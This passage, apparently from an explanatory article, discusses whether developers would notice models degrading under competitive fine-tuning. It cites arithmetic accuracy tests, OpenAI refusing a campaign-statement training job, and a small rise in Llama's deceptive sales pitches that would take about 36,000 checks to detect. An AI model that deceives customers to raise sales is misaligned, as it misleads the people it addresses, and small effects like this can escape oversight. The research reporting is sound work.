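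Developers would also intervene, which is the main point of the comparison with domestication. In the arithmetic market, rewritten instructions went straight into use. A developer who first tested each new version on 20 problems would almost certainly notice if its accuracy had fallen to 10 percent, because a version that weak has less than a one in 100,000 chance of solving even half of them. Companies that supply models can also refuse some kinds of training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on campaign statements, OpenAI's system rejected the job, though it accepted training on sales pitches and social media posts.

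Small side effects are much harder to catch. Suppose the rise in Llama's deceptive pitches, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, was real. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, a developer would need to check about 36,000 pitches from each version of the model. If the new version also sold more, the developer would have little commercial reason to check that many.
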